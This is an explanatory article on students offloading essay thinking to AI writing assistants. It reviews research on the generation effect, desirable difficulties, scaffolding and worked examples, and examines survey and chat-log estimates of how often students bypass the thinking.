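# Cognitive offloading to AI writing assistants, and whether scaffolds keep users thinking

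## What do cognitive offloading, the generation effect and scaffolding mean?

An AI writing assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that plans, drafts, corrects or criticises text on request. Two students can use the same assistant very differently for the same homework. Suppose Ines and Paul each have to write an argumentative essay on whether advertising does more good than harm. Paul pastes the question into the assistant, gets back a five-paragraph essay, changes some words to make it sound like him, and hands it in. Ines writes down her own claim, that advertising pays for news many people would otherwise go without, and asks the assistant for objections. She can answer all but one of them, and she narrows her claim to account for that one.

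The two essays might well get the same mark, but the assignment is mostly meant as practice in arguing, and Paul got very little of it. He is *bypassing*, which means having the assistant do the thinking that the task is meant to exercise. Ines is *engaging*, which means using the assistant for explanation, questions or criticism while doing that thinking herself. A student can easily do both in one sitting. Psychologists developed most of the ideas behind this contrast long before chatbots, in experiments with word lists, wooden blocks and rats in mazes, so applying them to essays takes some care.

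### Cognitive offloading

Ines and Paul are both doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that changes what information a person has to process in a task, so that the task takes less mental effort. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture instead of rotating it mentally, and programming a phone to remind one of an appointment. In an interview for the Psychonomic Society, *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, Gilbert gives the example of writing down a shopping list instead of memorising it. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* lists studies of the same behaviour in mental arithmetic, navigation and problem solving.

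Offloading is often sensible and is not harmful in itself. In experimental tasks, it can cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a study of how people use reminders. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Against Deskilling* that the effect of offloading on a skill depends on how the work a learner hands over relates to the skill they are trying to build. If Ines is doing an exercise in argument, she can let the assistant correct her spelling and still practise everything the exercise is meant to teach, but in a spelling lesson she would be handing over the skill she is there to learn.

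Paul's case differs from the older examples in how much can be offloaded. Someone who writes a shopping list still decides what to cook. An assistant can choose a position, give reasons for it and word the argument, all from one request that takes less time to write than the list. The good results with reminders are therefore weak evidence about the effects of offloading an essay.

### The generation effect

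Paul read an argument and Ines produced one. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, asked whether that difference matters for memory in about the barest case possible, a single word. Their volunteers, psychology students at the University of Toronto, worked through stacks of cards. In the "read" form, a card showed a complete pair:

> rapid – fast

In the "generate" form, the same card showed only the cue and a first letter:

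> rapid – f

The student knew that the rule for this stack of cards was "synonym" and had to supply *fast*. Other stacks used opposites (long–short), rhymes (save–cave), categories (ruby–diamond) and loose associations (lamp–light). Everyone said both words of each pair aloud once. The first experiment had 24 students and 100 cards. Immediately afterwards, the students took a test in which they picked, from each set of three words, the one that had been on a card.

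Slamecka and Graf used the first letter and the rule to constrain the answer so tightly that nearly everyone produced the word the readers saw. If people had made up their own words, they might have chosen ones they would have remembered anyway, making the comparison with readers unfair. The median error rate was 6 percent, and Slamecka and Graf left the wrong answers out of the scoring.

Students who generated the words recognised more of them and felt surer about the ones they got right. Four more experiments showed the same advantage when each student did both kinds of card, when nobody had warned them of a test, and when they had to write down the words from memory without a cue. The gap was not always large. In the last experiment, which used rhymes and gave one word of each pair as a cue, students recalled 68 percent of the words they had generated and 61 percent of those they had read.

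In the third experiment, producing a word helped students remember only that word. They recognised the printed cue no better on a "generate" card than on a "read" card, although they had to attend to it to answer. When Slamecka and Graf repeated the comparison with recall instead of recognition, the result was less clear, and they left the question open. If the benefit is similarly limited in essay writing, Ines will remember the reply she worked out better than the objection the assistant gave her.

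It is far from certain that the generation effect extends to writing an argument. Everyone in the Toronto experiments already knew the word *fast*, and Slamecka and Graf point out that a person who generates it is only retrieving something they know. Someone writing an argument about advertising has to produce something that isn't already in memory. The experiments also tested people within minutes. Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) report that later researchers found the effect with trivia questions and mathematical problems, though it can shrink or disappear under some conditions. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) turn the effect into general advice, saying that learners who look up an answer, or are shown it, give up a chance to learn whenever they could have worked it out from what they already knew.

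### Performance now, learning later

Paul may feel no loss, since the essay in front of him is good. Psychologists would call the essay's quality *performance*, which they distinguish from *learning*. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what can be observed and measured during practice or immediately afterwards, and learning as a relatively permanent change that lets a person still use the knowledge or skill after a gap or in a different setting.

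Either learning or performance can improve without the other. In a 1930 experiment described by Soderstrom and Bjork, one group of rats explored a maze for ten days without a reward and made as many errors as rats that were never rewarded. On the eleventh day, the experimenters put food at the end. The first group's errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start, so these rats had been learning the maze before it showed in their performance.

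Students can also do well in practice but learn little, which is the worrying case. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) had people practise calculating the volumes of unfamiliar solids, either one shape at a time or with the shapes mixed. The group that practised one shape at a time got more answers right during the session. A week later, that group solved 20 percent of new problems, while the mixed group solved 63 percent (quoted in Bjork and Bjork). A teacher who saw only the practice session would have chosen the less effective method.

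Learners also misjudge which way of studying works better. In another experiment that Bjork and Bjork describe, people studied six paintings by each of twelve artists and then tried to identify who had painted new ones. Most did better with artists whose paintings they had seen mixed in with other artists' work. Yet most believed afterwards that seeing one artist's paintings in a row had helped them more.

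So neither a polished draft nor a student's own impression is good evidence of learning. Researchers studying AI usually use an *unaided test* instead, which people take without the assistant. But by the definitions above, a test of learning also needs a delay, because an unaided test ten minutes after the session still measures something close to performance.

*Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) explains why smoother practice might teach less by distinguishing two quantities. *Retrieval strength* is how easily something comes to mind now, and *storage strength* is how well connected it is to the rest of what a person knows. Only retrieval strength shows in current performance. According to the theory, the higher the retrieval strength already is, the less storage strength a person gains from studying or recalling the item again. For example, recalling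 a formula after half forgetting it adds more storage strength than recalling it ten seconds after using it.

A *desirable difficulty*, a term Robert Bjork coined in 1994, is a condition that makes practice harder and slower but improves later retention or transfer. Examples include mixing problem types, spreading study over several days, and testing oneself instead of rereading. Having to generate an answer also counts, but only if the learner has enough prior knowledge, and enough cues in the situation, to succeed (Bjork, 2016, *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*). Bjork and Bjork remark that they have had to keep stressing the word "desirable" since the term was introduced. A student who doesn't know what a counterargument is, for example, gains nothing from trying to write one without help.

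### Scaffolding, and two ways of asking for help

A *scaffold* is temporary support that lets a learner do a task they could not yet do alone. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976 to describe help that lets a child do something "beyond his unassisted efforts". In their study, a tutor helped thirty children, aged three to five, build a pyramid out of 21 wooden blocks. The tutor let the children work out as much as they could. She began with spoken hints, stepped in further only when she had to, and chose what to do next based on whether the child had succeeded or failed.

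The last stage is *fading*, or taking the support away. Roy Pea, who was a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory at about that time, traces the word to 1989 but argues that the idea was part of scaffolding from the start. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) gives an example from the teaching of writing. In the 1980s, Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter gave young writers cards printed with sentence openings, as temporary prompts for moves that more advanced writers make unprompted.

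Pea calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence" rather than scaffolding. The person and the tool accomplish the task together, and may always have to. He does not object to this, and says fading is out of the question for many things people do with computers because nobody could do them otherwise. Whether essays are among those things depends on whether schools want students to be able to write without an assistant, which no experiment can settle. If schools do want that, Pea's test for any educational software is whether students still use the strategy once the tool is gone or were only parroting the forms it required.

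People who build and study AI tools use "scaffold" more loosely. A *cognition-preserving scaffold* is any feature of an AI tool intended to leave the thinking that matters for learning to the user. It may be a *guardrail*, which stops the assistant from giving the finished answer or text, or a *learning mode*, a setting that makes a general assistant guide and question the user instead of answering at once. These definitions don't require fading. Pea would not call an assistant a scaffold if it asked a student the same guiding questions in June as in September.

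Learners also choose what help to ask for. Researchers once tended to treat asking as a sign of dependence or immaturity, but in 1981 the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall argued that they were lumping together two kinds of request. In *instrumental* help-seeking, a learner asks for just enough help to carry on alone. In *executive* help-seeking, the learner asks someone else to produce the solution. Maier and colleagues apply the distinction to AI assistants, using fraction problems as their example. A learner can ask how to approach the problem or request the complete answer, which the paper calls answer offloading. The line is harder to draw with essays. "What is wrong with my second paragraph?" is instrumental and "Write my second paragraph" is executive, but "What should my second paragraph be about?" could be either, depending on what the student does with the reply.

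### What writing exercises

A student can hand over some parts of writing and keep others, whereas a fractions problem has an answer that the student either works out or receives. *AI in the Writing Process* (Siddiqui, Feliciano and colleagues, 2025) follows a long-standing model that divides writing into planning, "translating" (putting ideas into words) and reviewing. Writers move back and forth among these, and change their goals because of what they find out while composing. Paul handed over the planning and translating and did only a little of the reviewing, while Ines did all three and got help with the reviewing.

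Scardamalia and Bereiter, who used the sentence-opener cards, also distinguished two ways of composing. In *knowledge telling*, the writer uses the topic and the type of text as cues to recall relevant knowledge, then writes it down. In *knowledge transforming*, the writer works out both what is true and consistent and how to write it for the purpose at hand, and work on either problem keeps affecting the other. For example, when Ines tries to word a reply to an objection, she discovers that she does not believe her own reply and has to change her claim, so her essay no longer records what she thought when she started.

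Siddiqui and colleagues illustrate the difference with sentences from essays in which undergraduates used supplied documents to take a position on advertising. A sentence their raters coded as knowledge telling reported one source's view that advertising manipulates people without their awareness. A sentence they coded as transforming contrasted advertising's power to educate with the harm that exaggerated or pseudoscientific claims can do.

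Novices mostly tell, and did so before AI assistants existed, so taking the assistant away from Paul would not guarantee that he starts to rework his ideas. He might write down the first three things he knows about advertising and stop. AI also makes the coding less reliable, because raters judge the written sentence, and two thirds of the students in this experiment had a language model to help them. A model can write a sentence that weighs one claim against another as easily as one that repeats a source, so raters cannot be sure from the sentence that the student did any weighing.

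## What does learning science predict when an AI does part of the writing?

Long before chatbots, psychologists had results that bear on what Paul loses and what Ines keeps, though some are much stronger than others. Hundreds of experiments show that people remember single words better when they produce them, but experiments with whole texts are fewer and contradict one another. Research on teaching algebra offers Paul some support, because beginners often learn more from studying a finished solution than from trying to find one.

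### How large is the generation effect?

Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, estimate how much better people remember material they generate than material they read. Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), in *The generation effect: a meta-analytic review*, combined 445 results from 86 studies and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations for generating. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who generates does better than about 66 percent of those who read. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, covered 310 experiments and found that people remembered about 58 percent of what they had generated and 48 percent of what they had read. The gap is smaller in larger experiments, possibly because small studies that found no effect went unpublished. After adjusting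 for this, McCurdy and colleagues still estimated a gap of about 8 percentage points.

The average hides big differences between conditions. These are McCurdy and colleagues' estimates of the percentage of items people remembered:

| Condition | Read | Generated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 48 | 58 | 10 |
| Test after more than a day | 44 | 61 | 16 |
| Real words | 47 | 60 | 13 |
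| Numbers | 39 | 60 | 21 |
| Made-up words | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Same people read and generate | 46 | 60 | 14 |
| Different people read and generate | 50 | 57 | 7 |

Memory after a delay matters most for schoolwork, and the advantage of generating material over reading it grows after a day. But only about one comparison in twenty used a delay that long.

Generating a word gives no advantage when the word is made up. The usual explanation is that generating a word activates what a person already knows about it, and people know nothing about a made-up word like "dand". This is a problem for education, where the material is new by definition. McCurdy and colleagues respond by citing later experiments in which generating an answer did help people learn new information, even when their first answer was wrong, as long as someone then corrected it.

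Part of the gap also arises because people neglect the words they only read. In experiments, people remembered 45 percent of the read words when a list mixed them with generated words, and 49 percent when a list contained only read words. Memory for the generated words hardly changed. A student who writes four paragraphs and takes the fifth from an AI assistant might neglect the fifth in the same way.

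Slamecka and Graf's task allowed only one possible answer, whereas an essay question allows many. McCurdy and colleagues compared tasks that constrained the answer to different degrees. When people had to recall words without any cue, they remembered 48 percent of the words they had generated from a cue alone (open – ____), 35 percent when they had also been given a rule such as "opposite", and 30 percent when they had been given the rule and the first letters. Constraint made no clear difference on recognition tests. If the trend continued, free composition would have a very large effect on recall. The advantage may arise because people with more freedom choose more memorable words, but McCurdy and colleagues cite experiments that controlled for this and still found an advantage for less constrained tasks.

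Difficulty, however, made little difference. In experiments that compared easy with hard generation, the advantage over reading was about 18 points for easy generation and 17 for hard. Each experimenter decided what counted as hard, so this result isn't conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that an assistant helps people learn just by making them work harder. McCurdy and colleagues think the kind of thinking matters more than the amount.

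### How far are word lists from essays?

*Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) pooled 20 studies in which people either read a text or generated the same text. Generating had an average advantage of 0.41 standard deviations, almost exactly the figure for word lists. But participants generated text by filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences back in order. None of them composed their own text, so the tasks were further from writing than the phrase "text generation" suggests.

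The details are less encouraging than the average. The advantage was 0.63 in studies up to the year 2000 and 0.28 in later ones. For texts of more than 900 words it was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, though that figure is based on only twelve results. The six results from questions that required people to go beyond the text, which is closer to what an essay demands, also showed no reliable benefit.

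The mixed results seemed to fit a proposal by psychologists that a generation task helps when it prompts thinking that the text doesn't already prompt. The events in a story are already linked, so readers gain more from attending to the details, which filling in missing letters makes them do. Textbook passages tend to read as a series of separate facts, so readers gain more from working out how the sentences connect. In Schindler and Richter's data, unscrambling the sentences of informative texts had a large effect (0.77), compared with 0.23 for filling in letters.

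The same two researchers then failed to reproduce that result. Schindler and Richter (2025), in *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?*, report seven experiments with a total of 631 people. Participants either read twelve short passages from a psychology textbook as printed or put the six scrambled sentences of each passage in order, and then wrote down what they remembered. Some were student teachers with an upcoming exam on the material. Unscrambling did not improve recall in any of the experiments, and in four of them readers recalled more. In the experiment with a week's delay, readers recalled 34 percent of the ideas and unscramblers 25 percent. On a multiple-choice test, unscramblers did better in one experiment and readers did better in another.

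All four of those losses occurred when people had only two or three minutes per passage. Without a time limit, the groups recalled about the same amount, but the unscramblers took more than twice as long. Their comments suggest that the extra work did so little because several of them had sorted the sentences by surface clues, such as putting examples at the end, without thinking much about what the passage meant. Similarly, a student using an AI tool that requires three reasons before it will help can type three that meet the requirement without thinking much about them.

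The experiments provide strong evidence that people remember words and answers they produced better than ones they read. This probably extends to points and phrases a writer comes up with herself. The experiments provide little evidence about whether she gets better at arguing. The reason to expect that is the more ordinary idea that people improve at what they practise.

### What do people lose and gain by offloading?

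Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured both the benefits and drawbacks of offloading with a task on a tablet. Students at the University of Tübingen copied a pattern of twelve pictures of everyday objects by dragging the same pictures to the same places in an empty grid. They could see only the original or their copy at a time. They could memorise several pictures per look, or look again after each one and hardly use their memory. Twelve pictures are too many to hold in mind, so everyone had to look back sometimes.

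In the first experiment, half of the 172 students had to wait two seconds before the original appeared. They looked back at it less than the other students and did worse at the copying. After copying all twenty patterns, both groups took an unexpected test in which they rebuilt each pattern from memory, choosing from the twelve correct pictures and twelve new ones. The students who had waited did better on this test.

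In the second experiment, offloading still harmed memory when students knew about the test. But in the third, Grinschgl and colleagues forced some students to offload as much as possible, and those who knew a test was coming made up almost all of the loss. McCurdy and colleagues found something similar in the word experiments, where a warning about the test raised memory for read words by about 3 points and left memory for generated words unchanged. Knowing that you will need something later seems to provide part of the memory benefit of generating it. Paul expects never to think about advertising again, so he has no such reason to study his essay.

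The best-known study of offloading to computers has been only partly replicated. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported that people who typed trivia into a computer remembered less of it if they believed the computer would save it. People also remembered where they had stored a fact better than the fact itself. Newspapers called these findings the "Google effect". Another experiment in the same article had suggested that hard questions make people think of computers, but a 2018 project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* failed to reproduce it. Schooler and Storm reproduced the result about saving in 2021, but only when people had reason to trust that the computer would save the file.

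Saving a file can also help people with what they do next. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study two files of words, one after the other. Those who had been able to save the first file remembered more of the second, presumably because the first list no longer interfered with it. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) describes a later experiment by Runge and colleagues in which saving a word list also improved performance on arithmetic problems.

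Fabrizio and colleagues then looked for such gains in seven experiments, in which 892 students took screenshots of some artworks and only looked at others. Their memory was clearly worse for the artworks they captured. Taking screenshots didn't improve their memory for the source of the images or their arithmetic, and it modestly improved their recall of a second set of artworks only under lenient scoring. Most of these students weren't trying to learn anything, so they had little reason to use any spare capacity. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a student who hands over one part of an essay will think harder about the rest.

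In all these experiments, people handed over only the storage of something that already existed. Like the studies of reminders, the experiments are therefore weak evidence about essays. The loss may well be larger for a writer who never had the argument in mind.

### Why do people hand work over?

Saving effort is the obvious reason people offload, and the two-second wait shows that even a small difference in effort can matter. Grinschgl and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people rely more on memory as an aid becomes slower or more awkward, and more on the aid as it becomes easier to use. People's goals and a general tendency to avoid demanding thought also affect the choice. By this reasoning, an assistant that drafts a paragraph in a few seconds, in a window the student already has open, should be very tempting.

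In the same kind of copying task, *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* reports that people with lower short-term memory capacity also offloaded more, looking back at the pattern more often. The correlation between capacity and looking back was −0.27 in one session and −0.40 in another, with fewer than sixty people in each. If students behave similarly with essays, the weakest writers, who can do the least without help and most need the practice, will hand over the most work to the AI.

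People's confidence in their ability affects how much they offload, separately from the ability itself. In 2020 Sam Gilbert and his colleagues published three experiments on offloading memory to reminders. Participants could earn full points for every item they remembered unaided, or fewer points per item with reminders that let them remember more. They chose the reminders more often than was good for their score, even when the points were worth money. Those who most underrated their memory tended to have the strongest bias towards reminders, though underconfidence did not explain all of it.

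Gilbert's participants lost points when they relied too much on the aid, but Paul may lose no marks by relying too much on AI. As Maier and colleagues point out, a learner whose immediate goal is to finish a task saves effort by delegating it and gets little immediate reward for doing it himself.

### When does being shown work better than doing it yourself?

The evidence so far has mostly favoured doing the work, but a large body of research on teaching favours showing people the answer first. The best-known advocate of this approach is the psychologist John Sweller. His cognitive load theory starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner solving an equation may use all of that capacity searching for the next step and have none left to notice the method.

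In 1985 Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this with algebra. Some students alternated between studying a *worked example*, a problem with every step of the solution written out, and solving a similar problem. Others solved all the problems themselves. The students with examples needed less time and made fewer errors on later problems of the same type, but they had no advantage on problems of a different type.

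The advantage of worked examples also depends on the learner's experience. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues found in 2001 that trade apprentices at first learned to program relay circuits better from worked examples, but solving problems became the better method as they gained experience. Kalyuga and Sweller call this the *expertise reversal effect*. Their explanation is that experienced learners already know the method and have to use attention to match the example to what they know.

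*Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* proposes that whether learners do better by generating an answer or by studying one depends on how many parts of the material they have to consider together. Recalling "fast" from the cue "rapid – f" involves little else, so learners have plenty of mental capacity left to benefit from the difficulty. In a geometry proof, each step depends on several others, so a difficulty that helps with word pairs may overload a novice.

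By that standard, an argumentative essay is among the most demanding kinds of schoolwork, because the claim depends on the evidence, the evidence depends on the objections, and the wording depends on all three. Sweller's theory therefore gives a reason to show beginners a good argument before asking them to write one.

However, a finished essay is a poor worked example. An algebra example shows each step, but an essay shows only the result, without the claims the writer abandoned or the reasons she cut because they contradicted others. If Paul asked the assistant to explain why each paragraph was there, he would have something closer to what Sweller's students studied, though he would still have to study it.

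### Six predictions

Together these findings suggest what should happen when an assistant does part of the writing. Some of the predictions are much safer than others.

1. Writers will remember less of text they did not produce. This follows most directly from the generation effect, and the gap should be wider after several days than straight after the session. It should be narrower for a writer who knows she will have to discuss the essay in class. The failed experiments with scrambled textbook passages are a reason not to expect the same gap for every kind of text.

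2. The loss will fall mainly on the part of the work that the writer handed over. Slamecka and Graf's students remembered the word they produced better, but not the cue beside it. Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, take a related idea from the psychologist Gavriel Salomon, who argued that dividing work with a tool lets less skilled people do new things but holds back the particular skills they hand over. It follows that counting a student's requests to an assistant says less than looking at what she asked for. Whether the parts she keeps will *benefit* is much less certain, given what happened with the screenshots.

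3. Studying a good text from an assistant can still teach. Worked examples are the main reason to expect this, and people in several of the textbook experiments learned more from reading than from unscrambling. The important word is "studying". A student who copies the text into a document and changes some adjectives has done something else.

4. The best amount of help will depend on what the writer already knows. A novice may need to see an entire argument, while for a practised writer the same argument is at best redundant. Designers of tutoring software call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. One fixed level of help for a whole class will therefore be wrong for some of its members, and wrong for the same student at different times of the year.

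5. If a scaffold is optional, people will choose it too seldom. They are biased towards aids that save effort, and they tend to judge a method by how smoothly it goes. Experience may correct some of this: Bjork and colleagues suggest that learners who notice the benefit of generation in their own recall might go on to study new material more effectively. But noticing requires a test, and somebody who always writes with the assistant never takes one.

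6. People will dislike added effort even when it helps them. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, draw the same expectation from research on "productive failure", in which learners try a problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it, and find the work harder while it lasts. Schindler and Richter's experiments give this prediction only mixed support. In five of the seven, people who unscrambled the passages rated them harder to understand than readers did. Yet in three experiments they also reported more motivation for the task, perhaps because sorting sentences is a bit like a puzzle. Effort that feels like an obstacle between a student and her finished homework may go down less well.

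The last two predictions are about what people choose and feel, and the others are about what they learn, so a tool could do well on one set and badly on the other. For example, an assistant might teach a lot to students who use it as intended but have almost no effect on the class as a whole because hardly any students use it that way.

### One essay, handed over piece by piece

Suppose Ines writes her essay on advertising three times over, and hands the assistant a bigger part of the work each time.

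First, the writer asks the AI to correct her spelling and change nothing else. The claim, the reasons, their order and the sentences are all her own, so a week later she should remember them about as well as if she had worked alone. If she also wants to improve her spelling, a list of misspelt words to correct herself would help her more than a corrected text. She would probably find the list tedious and use a button to accept every correction at once if she had one.

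Next Ines gives the assistant her notes, with a claim, five reasons and two objections, and asks it for an outline. It drops two of the reasons and puts the stronger objection just before the conclusion. She then writes every paragraph herself. She will probably remember her points well but have more trouble explaining why they come in that order or recalling what the assistant left out. If she had chosen which reasons to drop, she might also have noticed that two of them conflict.

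How much this matters depends on her experience. If she has never organised an argument, the assistant's outline may teach her more than an hour spent trying to write her own, especially if the assistant explains its choices and she makes the next outline herself. If she has written twenty such essays, she would do better to make her own outline and ask the assistant whether anything is missing. Poquet and colleagues make a similar distinction between students' requests to an assistant. They class "Create an outline" as passive, because the student gives no direction, and "I think the main ideas of text B are — am I right?" as active. The active request takes longer to write and requires her to have ideas first, so she will probably make it less often than she should.

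Finally she asks the assistant which side to take, what the reasons are and how to answer the main objection, and puts all of it into her own words. This is still bypassing, though it looks like hard work and may feel like it to Ines. Much like the student with the card that reads "rapid – f", she supplies the words for content that is already settled. Poquet and colleagues label a text as derived from the assistant when more than half of its snippets share a run of five words with the assistant's replies, so by their measure she could still count as the author of the whole essay.

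She will probably remember the argument well, because she had to understand it to rephrase it. A test of what the essay said could therefore miss the lost practice. A better test would come a week later, without the assistant and on a new question, such as whether cities should close their zoos. If the predictions are right, having let the assistant fix her spelling won't affect how well she argues about zoos, but having let it supply the argument will leave her with less practice to draw on. She could reduce that loss by using the assistant's argument as an example to study. She would work out why each reason is there, put the argument away, rebuild it from memory, and look for an objection it doesn't overcome. This would take her nearly as long as writing the essay herself.

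## How many students bypass the thinking, and how can anyone tell?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many students use AI the way Paul does. Published estimates range from 8 percent to more than half, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers measured. Some asked students about their habits, some classified conversations or single messages, and some recorded students' keystrokes as they wrote essays, but all of them had to infer students' thinking from this indirect evidence.

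### One class, four answers

Suppose ten students in a class each write a 500-word essay, and asking the assistant for finished text counts as bypassing. Paul and a friend each have one two-message conversation, asking for an essay and then a longer one, and paste in the result. Three other students each have one twelve-message conversation, in which they ask once for a 50-word conclusion and use it. Ines and the remaining four each send twelve messages across four conversations and never ask for text.

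| What one counts | Bypassing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Students who asked for text at least once | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Conversations with such a request | 5 of 25 | 20% |
| Messages making such a request | 7 of 100 | 7% |
| Words in the essays that came from the assistant | 1,150 of 5,000 | 23% |

All four figures are correct. Counting by message gives the lowest share because Paul hands over everything in two messages, while Ines takes twelve to think something through. One newspaper could report that half the class has AI write for them, and another that students ask for something else in 93 percent of their messages.

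### What students report

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) analyses 634 students' answers to a survey conducted in the winter of 2024–25 at Middlebury, a selective college in Vermont. More than 80 percent of these students used AI for their studies. Among those users, 80 percent had it explain concepts and 23.5 percent had it write essays.

Contractor and Reyes asked 56 undergraduates and 51 college instructors to judge, for each of ten tasks such as proofreading and summarising, whether AI mostly works with the student or does the work for them. On average, 56 percent of AI users used it for a task judged to be done with the student, and 45 percent for one judged to be done for the student. The figures add up to more than 100 because many students do both. They also rest on the assumption that everyone uses AI for a given task in the same way, though one student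 may study an explanation and another may paste it into her answer. When Contractor and Reyes sorted answers to a survey from many countries in a similar way, the gap almost disappeared, at 65 percent against 63.

By contrast, Medzerian (2025), in *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning*, reports that most of the 1,000 US college students in another survey used AI for executive help, meaning to get solutions fast. The two surveys may not conflict, because a student who asks for an explanation ten minutes before a deadline could count as working "with" AI in one and as seeking executive help in the other. Both rely on students' own reports, and Contractor and Reyes warn that students may underreport uses they think improper.

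### What the companies can see

Logs don't depend on students' honesty, and the companies that run the assistants have a great many of them. For its 2025 report on students, Anthropic started with about a million conversations and kept roughly 575,000 academic ones, according to Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching*. Contractor and Reyes quote the two largest categories, which were designing practice questions, editing essays or summarising material (39.3 percent of conversations) and technical explanations or solutions for assignments (33.5 percent).

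These categories are little help in measuring bypassing because Anthropic counted explanations and solutions together. An explanation may help a student think, while a solution may let her skip the thinking. Anthropic also sorted conversations by how students approached them. Peters (2025), in *Empowering Educators*, lists four types, including direct problem solving, where a student wants a straightforward answer, and direct output creation, where she wants Claude to produce the material. These types come closer to separating students who think from those who bypass it, but Ines might ask for a straightforward answer to check one she has already worked out. Anthropic's later report, *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), covers AI users in general, so it doesn't update the student figures.

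Explanations or solutions featured in a third of Claude conversations, but 80 percent of Middlebury's AI users asked for explanations. Contractor and Reyes attribute the difference mainly to the unit of measurement, since the first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of students.

OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (August 2026) reported more than 460 million US messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year. OpenAI also examined conversations in which people of any age test themselves, and found up to 70 million a week. About 63 percent of these included answer-checking and 58 percent included the learner's own attempt. Signs of engagement are unsurprising here, because OpenAI had selected conversations meant for self-testing. It is perhaps more surprising that 42 percent contained no attempt by the learner. The 70 million can't be treated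 as a share of the 460 million, because the first figure counts conversations and the second counts US messages. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet separate productive practice from quick-answer seeking or offloading in homework use as a whole.

OpenAI's studies of all ChatGPT use are even less informative about students. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that three quarters of conversations in 2025 were about practical guidance, information or writing, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts tutoring at about one message in ten. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* shows that the same three uses led in the second quarter of 2026. But a label like "writing" gives only the topic, so it would cover both Paul and Ines. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also leaves out ChatGPT's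 education products, which many students use through their universities.

### Labelling every message

Researchers with smaller collections can label each message. For *AI in the Wild*, Karidi, Amir and Roll (2026) collected 2,078 chat logs from 821 students at the Technion in Israel, who earned a little course credit for submitting them. A language model gave each of the 15,887 messages two labels, one for the kind of thinking it called for and one for what it was about. Roughly half the messages were about the task, 30 percent about something the AI had written, and 20 percent about the student's own work. Karidi and colleagues gave every conversation equal weight, so that long ones didn't count more.

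The label for the student's own work is useful, because someone who writes "Here is my solution, where did I go wrong?" must have attempted a solution. The label for the kind of thinking is easier to misread. It comes from Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts up to evaluating and creating. "Rewrite this paragraph to be more concise" counts as creating, the top level, although the AI does the rewriting. Karidi and colleagues describe such requests as higher-level cognitive activity. The less flattering interpretation is in The Decoder's headline, *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. Karidi and colleagues also didn't check the model's labels against human ones.

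People find some messages hard to label too. *What the submission does not show* (2026) examines 59 chat logs from mathematics students. A student called Hanna asked about a matrix that cannot be decomposed. The researchers coded her question as handing over the problem because such a matrix would have disproved the claim she was working on, though the question could look like curiosity.

*From Dialogue to Task* (2026) argues more broadly that labelling messages in isolation leaves out when students contribute their own thinking and what they do afterwards. Researchers can recover part of this by looking at how each message builds on the assistant's last reply. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) has separate codes for answering the assistant's question, asking a related one, revising an idea and challenging an error.

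### How much, or what?

The simplest measure in a log is the number of messages. Poquet and colleagues tested whether this count is enough, using 564 messages from 97 university students who had to combine two opposing texts in an essay. They first grouped the students by number of messages and prior knowledge. The seven heaviest users sent about 25 messages each and wrote 2 percent of their essays themselves, while the lightest users wrote about 80 percent. The count was therefore a good indicator of who had written the text but a poor indicator of how students asked for help, since between 72 and 84 percent of messages were passive in every group.

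Then they grouped the same students by what they asked for:

| Group | Students | Messages each | Active messages | Essay written by student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full offloading | 41 | 5.5 | 4% | 61% |
| Comprehension offloading | 15 | 8.9 | 12% | 58% |
| Strategic offloading | 12 | 12.9 | 36% | 24% |
| Clarifying | 17 | 2.9 | 81% | 91% |
| No AI | 12 | 0 | – | 100% |

The clarifiers mostly asked what words and concepts meant, which would worry few teachers. The strategic group is harder to judge because these students gave the AI more direction than the full offloaders did but wrote much less of their essays. Poquet and colleagues think these students probably did some of the work of comprehension themselves, but the study has no measure of learning that could confirm this.

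Students who give an assistant precise instructions are not necessarily practising the skill the essay was meant to exercise. *Exploring how EFL students talk to and through AI to develop texts* (2026), a study of students writing in English as a foreign language, describes an "AI-dominant" group who used skilful prompts to have the AI do the composing. Only 25 percent of the students were in the "human-dominant" group, and another 14 percent were in a collaborative one.

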